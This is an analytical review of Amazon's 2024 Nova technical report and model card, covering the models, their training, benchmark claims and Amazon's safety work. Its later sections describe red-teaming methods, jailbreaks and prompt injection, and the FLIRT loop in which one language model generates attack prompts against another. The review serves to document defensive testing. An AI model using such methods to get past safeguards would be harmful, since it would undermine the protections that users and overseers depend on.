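# The Amazon Nova technical report and model card (2024)

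## What the report is and which models it covers

*The Amazon Nova Family of Models: Technical Report and Model Card* is Amazon's 48-page description of five foundation models that it launched in December 2024. Foundation models are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and that customers then adapt to many tasks. A technical report describes how well a model performs and, to some degree, how its developer built it. A model card describes what the model is for, how the developer tested it and where it falls short. For people outside the company, such documents are often the main evidence of what a developer checked before release.

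### Authorship, launch and editions

Amazon (2025) credits the report to its Artificial General Intelligence organisation and asks that "Amazon AGI" be cited as the sole author. An appendix names hundreds of contributors who each worked on Nova for at least a fifth of the programme's duration and measurably affected a model or service. The list is alphabetical by first name and does not give roles, so readers cannot tell who ran the safety tests.

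Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced the models on 3 December 2024 at re:Invent, the yearly conference of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Goldman (2024), in *Amazon’s new Nova models are part of its master plan*, described nearly two years of speculation about when, or whether, Amazon would release such models. VentureBeat's *Amazon launches Nova AI model family for generating text, images and videos* attributed the speculation to Amazon's having mainly built tools and platforms for developers and invested in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Nova made Amazon a competitor of Anthropic as well as an investor in it.

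Amazon sells Nova through Bedrock, a cloud service that also carries models from its competitors Anthropic and Meta. Amazon used Bedrock to run some of the comparisons in the report. Customers request access in the Bedrock console, as AWS showed in its launch post, and send their prompts to Amazon's servers. Rohit Prasad, who heads the Artificial General Intelligence group, gave the commercial reasoning in the launch press release. He said that Amazon had about 1,000 generative AI applications under way internally, and so had a good view of what application builders were struggling with (Amazon, 2024).

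The report first appeared with the launch, and Amazon submitted another edition to the preprint server arXiv on 17 March 2025. Quotations below follow the March 2025 edition. Its safety section seems to have been written before the launch, because Amazon still promises a tool for detecting its watermarks "soon after launch", more than three months after the models went on sale. The suggested citation gives the year as 2024. An undated copy of the report on a third-party website has the same safety section, including the phrase "iterate on these objections", where Amazon presumably meant "objectives". The speed measurements in that copy are from 29 November 2024, and many of its web references have access dates from the same month.

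So the March safety section is probably unchanged from December, but Amazon included no version history, and small changes would be hard to spot.

### The models

Three of the five models write text. The other two make pictures and video.

| Model | Takes in | Produces | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | Text | Text | 128,000 tokens of input |
| Nova Lite | Text, images, documents, video | Text | 300,000 tokens of input |
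| Nova Pro | Text, images, documents, video | Text | 300,000 tokens of input |
| Nova Canvas | Text, optionally an image | Images | 4.2 million pixels |
| Nova Reel | Text, optionally an image | Video | Six seconds at 720p, 24 frames a second |

A token is a word or part of a word. The limits in the first three rows are what Amazon calls the context length, the amount of material a model can take into account at once. Micro is the fastest and cheapest of the text models, and Pro is the most capable. All three can act as agents, breaking a task into steps and using outside software to carry them out. Canvas can also edit an existing picture, for example by repainting a region the user describes in words. Reel follows instructions about camera movement.

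Amazon lets customers fine-tune Micro, Lite and Pro on their own data, and distil larger models into smaller ones. A customer's altered version may not behave like the one Amazon tested, so the report's safety claims may not apply to it.

Amazon announced a sixth model, Nova Premier, in the same press release as the others, but planned to release it in 2025, and the report does not cover it. Amazon (2025) published a separate Premier report on 30 April 2025, as an addendum to the first.

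### How Amazon trained them

Micro, Lite and Pro use the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. Amazon trained each in stages, beginning with pretraining, in which a language model typically gains most of its general knowledge by learning to predict what comes next in an enormous body of material. Amazon used data from more than 200 languages, with particular emphasis on fifteen, including English, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Simplified Chinese.

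A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model on instructions, each paired with a good response. Some of Amazon's pairs included images or other media.

Next Amazon built a reward model, a separate model that learns from human preferences to score answers. In the usual method, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model then learns scores that would predict their choices. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

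P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88 per cent. Amazon does not give its own formula, but it cites the line of research this one comes from.

The last stage is preference optimisation, for which Amazon names two methods. In Proximal Policy Optimization, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the model towards higher-scoring answers, with a limit on the size of each step. Direct Preference Optimization uses the pairs of answers directly, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using an earlier copy of the model as the baseline. Amazon introduces both with the phrase "methods like", and does not say which Nova model received which, or in what order. Its stated aim was models "aligned with human preferences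 in both quality and responsibility", but it does not say whose preferences it collected.

Unlike the other Nova models, Canvas and Reel are latent diffusion models. One network compresses images or video frames into a compact numerical form, and a second learns to remove noise from that form. To make a picture, the system starts with random noise, removes it over many steps guided by the user's text, and then expands the result into an image. Amazon pretrained both models and then fine-tuned them.

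The report gives little information about the training data. Amazon lists four types of source: licensed data, proprietary data, open source datasets and publicly available data "where appropriate". It names no pretraining dataset, gives no quantities or proportions, and does not explain what the proprietary data consist of. Amazon disclosed slightly more a year later. The *Amazon Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on disclosure, records that Amazon acquired Nova data by licensing, crawling, synthetic generation and human creation or annotation. The 2024 list does not include synthetic generation, in which models produce training material for other models.

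Amazon also does not disclose how much computation training took or how many parameters any Nova model has (the adjustable values that training sets, and the usual measure of a model's size). It does name the chips it used, its own Trainium1 and Nvidia's A100 and H100, and reports that training on the Trainium1 clusters restarted in 6.5 minutes on average after an interruption. But it does not say how many chips it used or for how long, which an outsider would need to know to estimate the scale of training even roughly. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and readers cannot tell from the report whether Nova Pro exceeds that threshold.

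### What a model card is meant to contain

The model card comes from a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues. They were worried that developers released trained models with little documentation, and that people then used them in unsuitable settings. They proposed releasing each model with a short document in nine parts: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The factors were central to the proposal. A single accuracy figure can hide a model's failure for one group of people, so they asked developers to break results down by factors such as demographic group and conditions of use. One of the paper's two worked examples was a system that detects smiles in photographs, with error rates for different ages and genders.

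Following that template is voluntary, and developers of large language models have used the name "model card" for much longer documents with different contents. But Amazon had made public promises about what it would report.

In July 2023, Amazon and six other companies agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. One was to publish a report for every significant new model release within scope. Each report was to cover the company's safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as it could responsibly disclose them. It was also to cover significant limitations that affect where the model is suitable for use, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results, not just a description, of the adversarial testing used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy.

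Amazon's White House commitments covered models more powerful overall than the mid-2023 frontier, with GPT-4 and Amazon's own Titan among the examples given of that frontier. It is debatable whether the smaller Nova models qualify, but Amazon describes its outside testing as "in accordance with our commitment to the US White House" and doesn't exempt any model. It is therefore reasonable to judge the report against those commitments.

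In May 2024, sixteen companies including Amazon made a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. These repeated the earlier promise to report publicly on capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. They also asked each company to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The companies promised to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments, except for information that would increase risk or was commercially sensitive out of proportion to its benefit to society. A company could use this broad exception to withhold a good deal.

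Amazon covers these commitments in one paragraph, labelled "Our commitment to Responsible Scaling". It mentions signing the White House commitments, taking part in the UK and Seoul summits, and partnering with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It does not list what it had promised to report. Amazon published a safety framework in February 2025, as the Seoul text required, but the edition of the report it submitted a month later does not mention the framework. This is another sign that nobody had revised the safety section since the launch.

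### How the document is divided

The main text is 22 pages long. About 13 of those pages cover performance, with ten on the text models and the rest on Canvas and Reel. The section on responsible AI, Amazon's term for safety, fairness, privacy and related aims, runs from partway down page 17 to page 21. It covers Amazon's objectives, the methods it used to meet them, its evaluations and its red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce prohibited output. The report then describes the training hardware, and at the back it lists contributors and acknowledgements, which take up more space than the responsible AI section.

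Performance takes up a larger share of the report's tables than of its pages. Ten of the eleven tables report how well the models performed, and the other defines the eight headings under which Amazon sets its responsible AI aims. Amazon also reprints the prompts it used in its performance benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule). These fill about nine pages and let other people try to repeat the measurements, but Amazon supplies nothing comparable for the safety tests.

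Compared with the 2019 template, the contents list gives plenty of space to metrics and quantitative analyses but has no headings for intended uses, limitations or caveats. Some of the missing material appears in passing. For example, Amazon suggests advertising, marketing and entertainment as uses for Canvas and Reel, but it does not state in the report which uses it considers unsuitable.

Although the Amazon Nova technical report has "model card" in its title, it leaves out two of the things model cards were invented to provide. Amazon may well have given customers guidance elsewhere, since AWS also publishes service cards, which are closer in purpose to the original model card. In its service card for a later model, Nova 2 Lite, AWS (2025) advises customers to assess any AI service on their own content for each use they have in mind.

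## How well the models performed, by Amazon's account and by others'

In the report's first sentence, Amazon says the Nova models deliver "frontier intelligence and industry-leading price performance". In AI, "frontier" usually means the most capable models. Amazon then makes the narrower claims that Nova Pro has "the best combination of accuracy, speed, and cost", and that each text model is among the fastest, or sets new standards, within its "intelligence tier". Amazon never defines these tiers or says which rivals belong in them.

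The claim is strongest as a claim about value for money. Nova Pro can be the most capable model available on a fixed budget without beating Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost about four times as much. Amazon's tables and the launch prices are enough to test this version of the claim. The 2024 scores below are historical, because developers have long since replaced the models in those tables.

### Nova Pro against the strongest rivals

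The table gives a selection of Amazon's results, in per cent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Nova Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 85.9 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | 46.9 | 58.0 | 48.4 | 55.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 76.6 | 78.3 | 76.6 | 86.5 |
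| Big-Bench Hard | Varied tasks, from logic to word sorting | 86.9 | 93.2 | 83.0 | 89.2 |
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as using a word three times | 92.1 | 90.2 | 89.8 | 91.7 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programming problems | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 87.8 |
| MMMU | College-level questions that include images | 61.7 | 70.4 | 69.1 | 65.9 |

Amazon reports results on eight general text benchmarks, including the first five in this table. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats Nova Pro on seven of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro beats it on four and ties on one. GPT-4o is the closest match, beating Nova Pro on three, tying on one and losing on four. Nova Pro is furthest behind on difficult questions, especially GPQA and MMMU, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads by 11 points and nearly 9 points respectively.

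IFEval is the only one of the eight on which Nova Pro comes first, and its lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro is 0.4 points. Whether a gap that small means anything depends partly on the number of questions. For scores that are simple averages of right and wrong answers, Amazon gives a formula for the 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true success rates that would fit the observed score:

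margin = 1.96 × √(S × (1 − S) / N)

*S* is the score as a fraction and *N* is the number of questions. Nova Pro scored 0.89 on HumanEval's 164 problems, so the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 164), or about 4.8 percentage points. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84 to 94 per cent. GPT-4o's score of 90.2 per cent is well inside that range and only two problems higher than Nova Pro's, so the HumanEval scores don't show which model is better.

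The margin of error on IFEval is 1.8 points, so Nova Pro's narrow lead may also be luck. On GPQA the margin is 4.6 points for each model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 11-point lead is too large to be chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ten-point lead on MATH is clearer still, because that test has thousands of problems and the margins are only about one point. On SQuALITY, a test of summarising long stories, Nova Pro's score of 19.8 has a margin of 8.7 points, so its lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro's 19.1 is not evidence that it summarises better.

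### Price and speed

Price is a stronger argument for Nova. In *First impressions of the new Amazon Nova LLMs*, Willison (2024) converted the main models' launch prices into US cents per million tokens. The speeds beside his prices below are in output tokens per second. Amazon took them from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that benchmarks AI models.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Tokens per second |
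|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | 3.5 | 14 | 210 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 3.75 | 15 | 283 |
| Nova Lite | 6 | 24 | 157 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.5 | 30 | 190 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15 | 60 | 113 |
| Nova Pro | 80 | 320 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80 | 400 | 64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 125 | 500 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 1,000 | 163 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 300 | 1,500 | 57 |

Nova Pro scored higher than Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rival closest to it in price, on all eight text benchmarks, though sometimes only slightly, and was about 50% faster. It roughly matched GPT-4o on those benchmarks at less than a third of the price. Customers choosing among these models on value had good reason to pick Nova Pro.

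Gemini 1.5 Flash poses a stronger challenge to Amazon's claim that Nova Pro offered the "best combination" of accuracy, speed and cost. It cost less than a tenth as much as Nova Pro and ran almost twice as fast. Nova Pro was seven to nine points ahead on MMLU, grade-school arithmetic and reading comprehension, but the two were within two points of each other on the other five text benchmarks, with Gemini 1.5 Flash ahead on MATH. Whether Nova Pro was the best combination depends on how much a customer would pay for those extra points, and Amazon gives no rule for weighing accuracy against speed and cost.

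Amazon says that Nova Micro "sets new standards in its intelligence tier" on MMLU, GPQA, MATH and Big-Bench Hard, but it doesn't define the tiers. Micro scored well above Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which had almost the same price: 77.6 to 68.1 on MMLU, 40.0 to 33.5 on GPQA, 69.3 to 58.7 on MATH and 79.5 to 69.5 on Big-Bench Hard. It also beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wherever Amazon gives both scores. But GPT-4o Mini scored higher than Micro on all four benchmarks, so Amazon's claim is true only if GPT-4o Mini belongs to a higher tier, which readers can't check. The claim would be true if the tiers were price bands, since GPT-4o Mini cost more than four times as much as Micro.

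Nova Lite cost 40 per cent as much as GPT-4o Mini and beat it on seven of the eight text benchmarks, but it lost to Gemini 1.5 Flash on five.

Amazon calls the three models' runtime performance "state-of-the-art", but Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B produced tokens faster than any of them, and GPT-4o was faster than Nova Pro. Amazon's milder wording, that each is "one of the fastest" in its tier, fits the figures better. Prices per token are only a rough guide to what a customer pays because, as Willison pointed out, models divide the same input into different numbers of tokens, particularly when it includes images or video.

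### Agents, images and video

Amazon's boldest claim is that, as agents, Nova Pro and Nova Lite "set a new state of the art on these challenging benchmarks". It is unclear whether "these" refers to all four agent benchmarks in the section or only the three that use images.

The fourth, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model can choose the right software function and call it correctly. GPT-4o scored 68.9 overall, Nova Pro 68.4 and Nova Lite 66.6. Amazon's claim is therefore false on the wider reading, although Nova Pro answered in 1.0 seconds on average and GPT-4o took 1.5. The Nova models were also much worse than GPT-4o at refraining from calling a function when none of those available was suitable, which matters to anyone building an agent. GPT-4o scored 82.9 on this part of the test, Nova Pro 65.1 and Nova Lite 49.1, so Lite made an unwarranted call about half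 the time.

The three image-based benchmarks ask models to work from screenshots of websites. On GroundUI-1K, a model reads an instruction and predicts where on the screen the relevant button or field is. Nova Pro scored 81.4 and Nova Lite 80.2. The best rival, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 59.9, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16.3 and GPT-4o 13.4. This is Nova's clearest win in the report. The rivals' low scores suggest that their developers hadn't trained them to give screen positions in the form the test expects, so the result probably reflects this one skill more than general ability.

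On VisualWebBench, a mix of webpage tasks, Nova Pro scored 79.7 and Nova Lite 77.7, just ahead of GPT-4o's 77.5. On MM-Mind2Web, which tests single steps in using a website, Nova Lite scored 60.7, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 61.6. So the claim that both Nova models set a new state of the art is false even on the narrower reading.

Nova Pro also did well on video. On LVBench, which asks questions about long YouTube videos, it scored 41.6, compared with 33.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 30.8 for GPT-4o. It also led on captioning short clips, and it matched Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o on EgoSchema, another video question-answering test. These results fit with the GroundUI-1K score, since Nova did best on tasks that involved reading a screen or video and worst on hard reasoning problems.

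Amazon evaluated Canvas and Reel mainly by human preference. It hired an outside company whose annotators compared pairs of images or videos without knowing which model had made them. They preferred Canvas to OpenAI's DALL·E 3 in 54.5 per cent of comparisons and DALL·E 3 in 39.1 per cent, and the rest were ties. Canvas also led Google's Imagen 3 by 48.2 per cent to 46.5, but with about 1,000 prompts that difference is too small to show which model people prefer. Reel beat Runway's Gen-3 Alpha on video quality by 56.4 per cent to 33.7. Its biggest advantage was in keeping people and backgrounds stable from frame to frame, where it beat Luma 1.6 by 74.7 per cent to 20.2. Amazon excluded any image prompt that a filter in either system had blocked, so refusing a harmless request did not lower Canvas's score.

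### How fair the comparisons were

Confidence intervals account only for chance in which questions were chosen, not for differences in how each developer ran the test. Amazon's tables contain many such differences, including the number of worked examples a model sees before the question and the use of chain-of-thought prompting. This asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, which often raises scores on hard problems.

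Some of these differences put Nova at a disadvantage. On ARC-C, a school science test, rival models were given 25 worked examples and Nova was given none. On ChartQA, which tests chart reading, every model except Nova used chain-of-thought prompting. Nova had the advantage on GPQA, because Amazon used chain-of-thought prompting for Nova but, according to the report, not when it measured the Gemini and GPT-4o scores itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro still scored eight points higher. For DROP, a reading comprehension test, the report's text gives the number of worked examples for Nova as zero, but the results table and the appendix both give it as six.

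For competing models, Amazon used the highest score the developer had published, which was generous to competitors. Where there was no published score, it ran the test itself and marked the result as its own in the tables. Amazon also deserves credit for publishing its prompts and using outside measurements of speed.

The biggest omission from the tables is OpenAI's o1 models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI had released in September 2024. They work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI presented them as an advance in mathematics and science, the areas where Nova Pro was weakest. Amazon knew about them, because it cites OpenAI's o1 system card as a source for its GPT-4o scores. Leaving them out is defensible for the claim about value, because o1-preview was a different kind of product and cost nearly nineteen times as much as Nova Pro. But the claim of "frontier intelligence"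 is hard to assess without a comparison to the models that had most recently advanced the frontier.

### Reception at launch

Willison, a British programmer and co-creator of the Django web framework, tried the models the day after the launch. He found them "mainly competitive with the Google Gemini family" and thought Amazon might have earned a place "among the top tier of model providers". He described his tests as informal. Nova Pro wrote a correct program for loading a spreadsheet into a database, but when he asked it to convert a long US military budget document, it stopped around page nine and missed some of the tables. His main complaint was that getting a working key from AWS took 17 steps.

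Slator, a news site for the translation industry, called the early reactions "somewhat mixed". One commenter on X wrote that Nova had "lost on most of the benchmarks", without saying which. That is a fair summary of how Nova Pro compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not of how Nova Micro compared with Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. Much of the criticism, like Willison's, was about the difficulty of getting access. Willison was enthusiastic about the price, but told Slator's readers that the Nova models "aren't in the same quality class as Claude", which largely matches Amazon's tables.

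### What became of Nova

Amazon released a second generation, Nova 2, in December 2025. Later that month, according to Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025), Jassy put Peter DeSantis, who had overseen AWS's infrastructure and chips, in charge of the company's AI models. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher, took over frontier model research.

DeSantis was blunter than the 2024 report. He told CNBC in June 2026 that the company's models "haven't been at the very frontier" on the biggest and hardest jobs, according to *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Limiting the admission to those jobs leaves room for the claim that Nova was good value for ordinary work. But his statement is hard to reconcile with "frontier intelligence" in the usual sense, and it matches the weakness on hard questions that was already visible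 in Amazon's first tables.

A month later Business Insider reported that Amazon was winding down most of its flagship Nova models. The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul*, a Reuters story, lists Premier, Omni, Canvas and Reel among them but does not name Micro, Lite or Pro. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, some staff called the new arrangement "keep the lights on", meaning that existing customers would keep their support but development would no longer be a priority. Amazon told Reuters that it was still investing in the Nova models customers relied on and in "the next generation of frontier model research". The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* connected the change to layoffs and to the closure of a research lab Amazon had founded in 2024.

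Amazon launched the replacement under a new name, Ergo, at re:Invent on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) released it as an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. DeSantis acknowledged that Amazon "did go quiet for a little while" and said the company had needed time to retool, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026).

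Amazon again promotes Ergo on speed and cost, but this time it identifies the models it is comparing Ergo with. It groups them into open-weights models, current closed models and previous-generation closed models. On Amazon's internal software engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4, ahead of every open-weights model in the comparison and of the older closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The current closed models scored much higher, with 80.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 85.3 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn’t leapfrog anyone".

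## How Amazon says it made the models safe

Amazon groups its safety work on Nova under eight headings, which it calls the core dimensions of responsible AI (RAI). The headings come from AWS's general AI policy, and preventing harm is only one of them.

| Dimension | Amazon's definition, in brief | What Amazon did for Nova |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Considering the effects on different groups of people | Safety training; tests for bias |
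| Explainability | Understanding and evaluating what the system produces | Research into why the models behave as they do; a tool for customers |
| Privacy and security | Obtaining, using and protecting data and models properly | Removal of some personal data; limits on access to data and trained models |
| Safety | Preventing harmful output and misuse | Safety training; filters; red teaming |
| Controllability | Having ways to monitor and steer the system | Safety training; partnership with METR |
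| Veracity and robustness | Producing correct output, even from unexpected or hostile input | Safety training; work on resisting attacks |
| Governance | Building good practice into the supply chain, from provider to deployer | Expert reviews during design and development |
| Transparency | Letting people make informed choices about using the system | Watermarks and provenance data |

Some of these definitions would be hard to fail, since a company could consider the effects on different groups and still release an unfair model. *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI*, posted on the company's research site, Amazon Science, the day after the launch, defines fairness more strictly, as consistent quality of results across groups, which could be measured.

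Amazon turned the dimensions into detailed "design objectives", which drew on laws, voluntary frameworks and its commitments to customers. The report doesn't include them. The closest public equivalent is *Responsible use*, in AWS's user guide for the first-generation Nova models, which lists the kinds of content the company moderates, such as promotion of self-harm, child abuse, hate groups, malware and misinformation that endangers health. Some entries call for judgement, such as the one that makes an exception for full nudity in a scientific or educational setting.

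One rule in the guide, under the safety dimension, is that Nova shouldn't help with malware or cyber-crime. Following the methods in the report, Amazon would write sample conversations in which a model handles such requests properly, build a filter to catch these requests, and test the model with more of them to see whether it still helps. Amazon describes each step only in general terms and gives no worked example.

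Amazon had specialists test the models' knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The guide's list doesn't include these weapons, but AWS says the list is incomplete.

### Safety training

The first layer of protection is the pretraining data. Amazon says it curated this data to suit its aims for the models' behaviour, but the only specific step it mentions is removing or disguising certain types of personal data "when feasible". It doesn't say whether it removed hazardous material, such as technical writing about weapons.

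For the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, Amazon wrote responsible AI demonstrations in several languages. Some were a single question and answer, and others were longer conversations. Amazon ran studies of helpfulness and harmfulness to decide how much of each kind of data to include. A model trained on too many refusals may refuse harmless requests.

Amazon was still dealing with this problem a generation later. *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, describes tests of Nova 2 by Amazon and Chatterbox Labs, a testing company now part of Red Hat. They found that adding more data didn't steadily improve the model's defences, partly because some of the data was meant to stop it refusing too much. One intermediate version was slightly harder to attack than a later one that was better at programming. Both organisations had an interest in presenting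 the project as a success, which makes this admission more credible.

For the last stage of training, Amazon added a reward model for responsible AI to the general one described earlier. According to Amazon Science, the company's own annotators labelled its training data, which covered all eight dimensions. A separate score is useful because people who judge answers on quality alone might prefer a thorough answer to a dangerous question over a refusal, and the second score can count against that answer. Amazon doesn't explain how it combined the two scores, although that choice would affect how much helpfulness Nova gives up for safety.

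When its tests exposed a weakness, Amazon collected similar examples and added them to the next round of training. This should help Nova resist attacks that resemble ones Amazon already knew about, but it is less clear how much it helps against new ones.

### Filters

Amazon also added two moderation models. The input model screens prompts for malicious or illegal material and for attempts to get around the main model's training. These attempts include jailbreaks, in which a user words a prompt so that the model drops its restrictions, and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model will read. The output model screens the main model's answers.

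Amazon says the filters let it "respond more quickly" to new threats and to gaps in the main model's training. Amazon can update a filter without changing the main model, whereas changing the main model's behavior means fine-tuning it again and checking that nothing else has got worse. If a harmful prompt gets past the input filter and the main model answers it, the output filter may still catch the answer. This protection is weaker if the same way of disguising a request tends to get past all three models.

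Filters can also block legitimate requests. AWS advises customers whose prompts are moderated to check them against its guidelines and reword them. Its user guide also has a page on customisable moderation settings for Lite and Pro, so protections may differ between customers. That makes it important to know which protections were on during testing, but Amazon doesn't specify them in the report.

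### Watermarks

Canvas and Reel put an invisible watermark that software can detect into each image or video as they generate it. Amazon says it made the watermark more robust to rotation, resizing, colour inversion and flipping. Reel marks every frame of a video, and Amazon says the marks withstand H.264, a common compression format. The detector gives a confidence score instead of a yes or no, which helps when someone has edited the picture. But Amazon gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how often the detector misses a watermark or wrongly reports one in an ordinary photograph.

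Canvas images also carry C2PA metadata, which records a file's origin in a format developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Metadata is easy to strip from a file, so the watermark is a useful backup. Reel's videos have only the watermark, and Amazon describes no equivalent for text.

Amazon lists watermarking under transparency because a watermark helps people find out that an image came from an AI model. It doesn't prevent anyone from making a harmful image. In the month of the launch, AWS (2024) also announced service cards for all five models, covering their intended uses and limitations.

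### Benchmarks and open requests

Amazon names three public benchmarks it used to test the models' behaviour during development. BOLD, which Amazon created, has more than 23,000 English prompts about professions, gender, race, religion and political ideology. A model completes sentences such as "A flight nurse is a registered...", and the test measures how toxic the completions are. RealToxicityPrompts also measures the toxicity of completions. MM-SafetyBench covers models that accept images as well as text.

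Amazon Science lists several other public Amazon datasets, including one of questions with false assumptions, such as which part of Canada a Polish village is in. Amazon Science doesn't say whether the company tested Nova on them.

Amazon built private benchmarks too, with examples for each dimension. It kept adding cases from its red teaming, partly to avoid overfitting, in which a model does well on a test's particular questions without improving in general. But Amazon also used red-team failures to guide what it added to the training data. If the new test cases closely resemble the new training examples, a better score may show only that the model has learned to handle those cases.

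Amazon and Chatterbox Labs took more care to separate testing from training with Nova 2. Dupuy and colleagues kept the test prompts from everyone at Amazon, including the Amazon staff on the testing team, and gave the training team only general findings. The 2024 report mentions no similar separation for the first Nova models.

The private tests also seem to cover fewer languages than training did. Amazon Science lists English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Japanese, Hindi and Arabic. That leaves out six of the fifteen languages Amazon emphasised in pretraining: Dutch, Hebrew, Korean, Russian, Simplified Chinese and Turkish.

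Amazon used one group of test sets to check whether the models kept to the company's aims. Because a model could get a perfect score on harmful prompts by refusing everything, Amazon also used larger sets, modelled on ordinary use, to count false refusals.

Amazon added red teaming because fixed benchmarks mostly test "plain" intent, where the user openly asks for prohibited content. Someone determined to get such content will probably disguise the request, and a model that refuses the open version may answer the disguised one. But Amazon also had experts write adversarial prompts for some of its private benchmarks.

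### Red teaming inside Amazon

Data analysts and subject experts at Amazon regularly attacked the models during development. They wrote adversarial prompts by hand, then produced more by changing their language, structure or medium. They assessed each alteration on how well it worked, how likely it was to succeed and whether it was new to that version of the model. Amazon says they identified or developed more than 300 distinct techniques and tried them singly and in combination. It sorts the techniques into seven categories.

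According to Amazon Science, the testers started with requests the model had already refused, disguised them, and measured how it responded. Because the underlying request stayed the same, they could attribute a failure to the disguise. The figure of 300 techniques shows how widely Amazon searched, but not how well the model resisted them.

Besides testing for offensive text, Amazon looked at whether attackers could extract sensitive data, get a model to take unauthorised actions or make the service unavailable. It considered both the developers who build applications on Nova and the users of those applications.

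To test on a larger scale, Amazon adapted an automated method called FLIRT, short for Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming. It works in a loop:

1. People supply seed prompts that may break one of Amazon's rules.
2. A second language model, the "red-LM", reads some of the seeds as examples and writes new prompts like them.
3. The model under test answers, and Amazon evaluates the answers.
4. The prompts that produced a prohibited answer become examples for the next round.

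The red-LM doesn't need retraining between rounds because it learns from the examples in its prompt. Amazon extended the loop to longer conversations, several languages, and images. Amazon says it also used the loop to look for false refusals but doesn't explain how.

Amazon researchers had already published results for the original method and presented them at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in November 2024. *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested it on Stable Diffusion v1-4, an image generator, and on four variants with added safety measures. About 80 per cent of FLIRT's prompts made the ordinary model produce an unsafe image, compared with about 30 per cent for an earlier automated method. Against the safer variants, the rates were about 60 and 20 per cent. FLIRT also outperformed the earlier method on GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small text model.

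None of these models is a Nova model, so the results are evidence that FLIRT can find weaknesses, but they don't show how many it found in Nova. A high success rate can also overstate how much the method discovers. Mehrabi and colleagues reported that their most effective strategy sometimes repeated the same or similar prompts.

The loop also depends on the person or program that judges the answers. If the judge misses a harmful answer, the loop discards the prompt that produced it. Mehrabi and colleagues reversed up to a fifth of their judge's decisions and found that the method still worked. But when Amazon tested Nova 2, Dupuy and colleagues had to update their automated judge as the model's answers changed, to keep the judge's accuracy above 95 per cent.

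### Tests by outside specialists

Amazon names four outside partners that tested the models and says it picked them for their standing in the industry, their work with other AI developers and their contributions to standards. It used their feedback while developing the models, so they may have tested versions different from the released ones. Amazon doesn't specify which of the five models each partner tested.

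ActiveFence, a content moderation and AI safety company, had the broadest task. It produced more than 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories. Some were meant to elicit harmful content, such as hate speech or political misinformation, and others to manipulate the model or extract sensitive information.

ActiveFence, now called Alice, published its own account of its work on the first Nova family in March 2025. In *How Alice Helps Amazon Build Safer Models*, Berger (2025) writes that the company cut red teaming "from weeks to mere hours" and gave Amazon the data it needed to fix the problems found. The article is marketing by a supplier and includes no results, and faster red teaming isn't evidence that the testing was thorough.

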